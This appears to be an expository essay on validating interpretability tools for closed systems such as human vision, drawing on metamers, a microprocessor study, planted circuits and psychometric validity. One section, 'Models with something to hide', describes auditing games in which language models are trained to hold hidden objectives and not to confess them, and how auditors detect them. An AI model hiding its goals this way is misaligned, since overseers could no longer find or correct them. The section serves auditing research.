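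People often could not recognise metamers made from late network stages at all. This was true of vision and hearing networks, whether or not they were trained with labels. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier to recognise but did not make them fully recognisable. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people failed on, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks. Recognisability did not simply follow from how well a network predicted brain activity, so a network chosen for those predictions could still fail this test.

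Metamers that people cannot recognise show that a network can succeed without information that people need. They would be evidence against ConvNeXt as a model of human strategy, even if people did well on every mask made from it. This evidence would not apply to smoothed-gradient saliency, which might still describe ConvNeXt correctly.

Combining the two techniques would test a network and an attribution method together. An experimenter could mask a photograph, then generate a metamer of the masked version by changing only the visible pixels. The mask would determine where the information is, and the metamer would keep only what the network retains from those pixels up to the chosen stage. If people recognised the masked photograph but not its metamer, the map would have highlighted a region that is useful to people, but the network would be using different information from it. If they recognised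 both with a similar accuracy pattern, the network and people would probably be using similar information in that region, though people could still rely on a different part of the photograph when they see all of it.

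## Validating interpretability tools when the system of interest is closed

Masks, metamers and conflicting images can provide evidence about people, but nobody can check the conclusions against the strategy a person actually used. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes several ways to validate a test. The most familiar compares test scores with a criterion, a separate measure of what the test is supposed to predict. An air force, for example, can correlate recruits' scores on an aptitude test with how well they later fly. Construct validity concerns the harder case, in which a test is meant to measure something that nobody can observe directly.

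There is no independent measure of a person's visual strategy, so poor performance on a network's masks can be evidence against either the network or the interpretability tool. Auditors looking for hidden goals in an AI model face a similar problem. They can test their tools on a system that somebody already understands, build a system with a known answer, or check whether tools with different weaknesses agree. The MAPS calibration did not use fully understood systems, because Muzellec and colleagues could see the networks' attribution maps but not the strategies behind them.

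### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that ran early home computers. Hobbyists and engineers had reconstructed its wiring from photographs, so a simulation could run the chip and record every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as three behaviours and analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

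| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | Transistors carry out simple operations and none is specific to a game |
| Relate each transistor's activity to the screen | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Regions have rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
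| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

Jonas and Kording found that removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games from starting in 1,560. If they removed every transistor in turn, the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Removing certain transistors does stop Donkey Kong from starting, but it would be a mistake to conclude that those transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. MAPS involves a similar inference, from the fact that hiding pixels lowers accuracy to a claim about how people normally recognise the object.

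Another method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's future activity. It correctly detected that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, which holds intermediate results. But it also falsely detected communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The true and false connections would have looked equally credible in a brain.

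Jonas and Kording judged these results against an electrical engineering student's understanding of a processor. That is a demanding standard for any single method, and they did not score how close each one came. They also simulated only the start of each game, which uses a small part of what the chip can do.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising freely from chips to brains, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. The chip is deterministic and has one type of transistor, and researchers can run any experiment on it. However, a system that is simpler overall can still be harder for a particular method to analyse. They allow that studying the responses of single units may suit brains better if brain areas are more modular, though they suspect this modularity is partly an illusion. A failure on the chip should therefore count most heavily against methods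 whose assumptions the chip satisfies at least as well as a brain does.

### Captions that a network might read

With a network, researchers can try to control which feature it relies on, then check whether an interpretability tool identifies that feature. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained four networks to classify photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed on it. For one network, the caption always named the object. For the others, the researchers replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They then tested each network on photographs without captions and concluded that it had relied on the picture if its accuracy stayed high.

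Fifty people looked at attribution maps from two of the networks, one trained with accurate captions and one with random ones. Each person did six tasks, covering three kinds of object and two attribution methods. In each task they saw four photographs with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were.

Participants identified the more important of the two only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. With 300 judgments, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the result is clearly poor even allowing for repeated answers from the same people. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The attribution methods were integrated gradients and smoothed-gradient saliency, the latter being the method that MAPS favours. Whenever one led people to the right answer, the other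 did not.

The planted truth is less certain than it appears, because Kim and colleagues controlled the captions but not whether the networks used them. A network might rely on the caption when there is one and still classify accurately from the picture when there isn't, so high accuracy without captions doesn't show that it normally ignored them. For the network trained with accurate captions, people thought the caption mattered more than the picture when the object was a cab. Kim and colleagues counted this as an error, but people may have been right. Testing the network on a photograph of a cab with the caption "cucumber" would have shown which cue it relied on.

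The result for the network trained with random captions is more convincing, because its captions contained no information about the object. Even for this network, people saw no difference in importance between the caption and the picture of a cab.

Kim and colleagues also tested their own tool, TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept. They train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activity for examples of the concept from its activity for other images. The direction $v_C$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary then represents concept $C$. If $h_k$ is the score for class $k$ as a function of that layer's activity, the result is

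$$\text{TCAV} = \text{share of images in class } k \text{ for which } \nabla h_k \cdot v_C > 0$$

These results closely followed the networks' accuracy without captions. TCAV requires access to a network's internals, however, so it cannot replace MAPS for people.

The 52 percent measures how well people read maps, which depends on more than the maps' accuracy. A caption is small and legible, and may attract attention even if most of the high scores lie elsewhere. MAPS avoids this problem because nobody has to interpret a map. The captioned networks would still make a good test of MAPS. An experimenter could first use conflicting captions to establish which part of the image a network relies on, then treat the network as a closed system and check whether MAPS prefers masks that show that part.

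### Networks that contain a known circuit

A more direct approach is to control the computation itself. Tracr compiles simple algorithms into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know its circuit exactly, meaning the components and connections that together perform a function. But as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench*, these networks are unlike trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero.

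Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to copy the compiled circuits. They ran a network on one input, replaced one component's activity with its value for another input, and made the corresponding replacement in the compiled version. Training penalised any difference between the two outputs, but this penalty can miss components whose effects cancel. If the algorithm computes $3x + 2$, one component could do this correctly while two others compute $x$ and $-x$. Replacing the first component's activity would give the right result, so the other two would go undetected. To catch such pairs, they added a penalty for any change in output when they replaced the activity of a component outside the circuit.

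Tests on 16 of these networks separated two circuit-finding methods that had looked equally good on circuits identified by hand. ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect on the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn what to remove (p ≈ 0.0004). But the trained networks had very small gradients, perhaps because training continued until they copied the circuits perfectly, so gradient-based methods may have done badly for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary networks.

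This also weakens Gupta and colleagues' argument that the benchmark is a worst case, so a method that fails on these small networks will not work on large ones. A method that needs healthy gradients could fail here and still work on a large network. The same caution would apply to ranking attribution methods on such networks, since most of these methods use gradients.

Known circuits are also useful for checking evaluation methods. Researchers usually evaluate a proposed circuit by replacing the signals outside it and scoring how closely the output matches that of the whole network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether, of two circuits of equal size, the one that better reproduces the network's answers on new inputs also gets the better score. Matching the sizes ensured that neither circuit had an advantage from keeping more components.

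On one task from *InterpBench*, a worse circuit received a better score than the known one in 1.1 percent of comparisons when the replacement signals came from other inputs, and in 71.7 percent when the replacements were zeros. The circuits that wrongly scored better agreed with the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average. Among circuits that existing methods had found in ordinary language models, the worse of two circuits also scored better in 13 to 24 percent of comparisons, depending on the method, even when the replacements came from other inputs.

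Geng and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the altered conditions in which the remaining components operate. Restoring selected signals from the intact network reversed 96 of the 100 wrong choices they picked for this test. Grey pixels in a masked image may similarly distort a network's processing. However, the comparison between zeros and other replacements is somewhat uneven, because Geng and colleagues also used signals from other inputs to measure which circuit was better.

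Planted circuits remain scarce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training procedure to 30 more candidates and kept the eight that passed a check. According to the study, no established method provides provably correct circuits for real transformers. If circuits that are easy to plant are also easy to find, a benchmark built from the ones that passed will make tools look better than they are.

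### Models with something to hide

In auditing games, researchers plant a behaviour instead of a circuit. They train a language model to have a hidden objective, and auditors try to find out what it is. Three of four human teams succeeded in a 2025 game described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. The agent investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, with up to ten guesses per attempt.

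They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. These choices greatly affected how often the agent succeeded. Averaged over tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest combination, documents with the milder training against confession, and in 22.2 percent on the hardest, conversations with the stricter training.

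Tools that read a model's internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the stricter training. Part of this reversal may have occurred because Sheshadri and colleagues refined the tools on 12 models that had all received the milder training. They warn that a benchmark with only one kind of training can create false confidence.

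The most successful tool used only the target model's inputs and outputs. A second model wrote many text openings for the target model to continue, which raised overall success from 35.5 to 58.0 percent. This is encouraging for the study of closed systems, although an experimenter can't sample hundreds of continuations from a person.

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 specially trained models with their originals. They gave both versions 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtracted one version's internal activity from the other's, and averaged the difference for each of the first five words or word fragments. The averages revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For example, a model trained on false facts about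 baking cakes produced words about cooking.

An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the planted behaviour less well. *Diff Mining* (2026) also found planted beliefs by comparing a model before and after training, but used only the model's outputs. For example, it found the word "chocolate" in a model trained to believe that reward models, which score answers during training, favour recipes containing chocolate.

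Someone studying a person has no earlier copy of that person to compare against, so a success that depends on such a comparison is weak evidence that a tool works on closed systems. Planted cues in photographs could also be artificially easy to find, because a caption always printed at the bottom of the picture is much easier to locate than a bird's beak, which changes position, size and angle.

### When independent measures agree

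Researchers can also study people directly by measuring the same strategy in several ways. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explain that different methods for measuring the same thing should agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different things should differ (discriminant validity). Testing both requires at least two methods and at least two things to measure.

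The Bubbles experiments on faces provide a suitable pair, since people used different regions to name a person and to judge an expression. Suppose researchers also asked people to click on the parts that matter for each task. These correlations between the resulting maps are invented:

| | Bubbles, naming | Bubbles, expression | Clicks, naming | Clicks, expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles, naming | 0.85 | | | |
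| Bubbles, expression | 0.60 | 0.80 | | |
| Clicks, naming | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 | |
| Clicks, expression | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The diagonal shows the reliability of each measure. The method affects the maps more than the task does. Maps of the same task made with different methods agree at 0.45 for naming and 0.50 for expression, while maps of different tasks made with the same method agree at 0.60 for Bubbles and 0.70 for clicks. A researcher who reported only the 0.45 and 0.50 would see reasonable convergence and miss this effect.

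Existing results for clicks hint at the same pattern. In the study by Fel and colleagues, networks' scores on the two sets of click maps agreed better with each other than with their scores on the behavioural test, perhaps partly because players in both click games had to choose what would help somebody else.

With three methods, one can even estimate how well each measures the truth without observing it. Suppose Bubbles, clicks and a network's attribution map each reflect the human strategy plus errors that are unrelated across methods. Let $r_{BC}$, $r_{BN}$ and $r_{CN}$ be the correlations between the pairs, with $N$ for the network's map. The correlation between the Bubbles map and the true strategy is then

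$$\lambda_B = \sqrt{\frac{r_{BC}\, r_{BN}}{r_{CN}}}$$

If the three pairwise correlations are 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56, the estimated validities are 0.6 for Bubbles, 0.7 for clicks and 0.8 for the network's map. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. The validity of human importance maps is also unknown.

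The estimates depend on the assumption that the methods' errors are unrelated. If a shared error raised the correlation between Bubbles and the network's map from 0.48 to 0.68, the estimates would rise to 0.71 for Bubbles and 0.95 for the network's map, and fall to 0.59 for clicks, even though the clicks had not changed. A shared tendency to favour the middle of the picture would produce such errors. Subtracting each method's average map over all photographs would remove much of this effect.

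Muzellec and colleagues have two of the three measures for their 40 photographs, and their data and code are public. They compare how people perform on Bubbles images and on masked images, but they don't report how similar the maps are. To compare the maps fairly, one would blur the network's map as much as the Bubbles map, then test whether two maps of the same photograph agree more than maps of different photographs. To add the third measure, twenty people could each click on all 40 photographs, giving 800 responses.

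Agreement between performance on Bubbles images and on masked images is weaker support than it seems. Both experiments hide most of the photograph, which could push people towards the same unusual cues. Clicks don't have this problem, but they depend on people's insight into their own vision. Adding faint noise to the whole picture would avoid both weaknesses.

MAPS also needs a discriminant test. The hand-made cut-outs show that consistency differs from accuracy, but consistency could still reflect how legible an image is in general. Researchers could train one network to name faces and another to judge expressions, then make masks from both. When people name faces, the naming network's masks should preserve people's accuracy pattern better than the expression network's masks, and the reverse should hold when people judge expressions. If one network's masks did better on both tasks, they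 would probably just be easier to see.

### Do people resemble the systems used for calibration?

Results from known and planted systems apply to people only if the tool works in much the same way on both. Even if the link between behaviour and attribution maps holds for pairs of networks, MAPS also requires it to hold between a network and a person, which no experiment on networks can establish. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes a similar concern that results on synthetic networks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers, but the difference between a network and a person is much larger.

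Researchers can at least test whether the calibration holds across smaller gaps, such as from one network family to another. The MAPS study includes several closely related networks, such as VGG16 and VGG19. A stricter calibration would set aside a whole family, choose the attribution method and pixel budget using the rest, and then treat a member of the missing family as the closed system, with a partner from another family. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* similarly keeps related cases together when it splits its data, so that a tool can't succeed by recognising a near copy.

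Muzellec and colleagues list seven designs: AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, Vision Transformers and Swin Transformers. Even if the calibration worked on all seven, the failure rate among similar designs could still be as high as 35 percent, at 95 percent confidence. All the networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so a held-out architecture would have had much the same training as the others. Networks trained on video, or trained to resist small image changes, would be a harder test.

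The calibration should also include looser matches, since ConvNeXt matched people less closely than ResNet-50 matched its partner. Some of the 55 possible pairs of networks probably agree about as loosely as ConvNeXt and people do. If the calibration works for close pairs but fails for loose ones, there is little reason to trust it with people.

Monkeys are a useful intermediate case because, although they also have no attribution map to check against, experimenters can record from and silence their neurons. If MAPS wrongly predicted which neurons matter for a monkey's decisions, applying it to people would be hard to justify.

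An experimenter could also teach people a known strategy. Suppose a computer draws invented creatures whose tails and ears vary independently. One group learns to sort them into two species by the tail, and another learns to sort the same pictures by the ears. Anyone who sorts them well must be using the assigned feature. The experimenter trains one network on each rule, checks that it follows the rule, and shows masks from both networks to both groups. MAPS should match each group with the network that learned the same rule.

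With 40 pictures, 36 responses per mask and one pixel budget, this test would take 5,760 trials after training. Running it with three sets of creatures would take 17,280 trials, less than half as many as the Bubbles maps needed, and would give six matches to get right. Guessing would get all six right one time in 64. People would be applying a rule they had just learned, which differs from recognising a dog at a glance, but the closed system would still be a person and the experimenter would know the answer.

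The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as failure, for example any wrong match among the six. Otherwise they could explain away a mismatch by saying that people had learned the rule differently from the network. For the calibration on unfamiliar families, they could fix the pixel budget in advance and require the average correlation to exceed 95 percent of those obtained by shuffling the method names. Jonas and Kording could inspect every transistor in the chip, yet they were wrong about its rhythms. They could notice this because they had expected much sharper peaks than they found.
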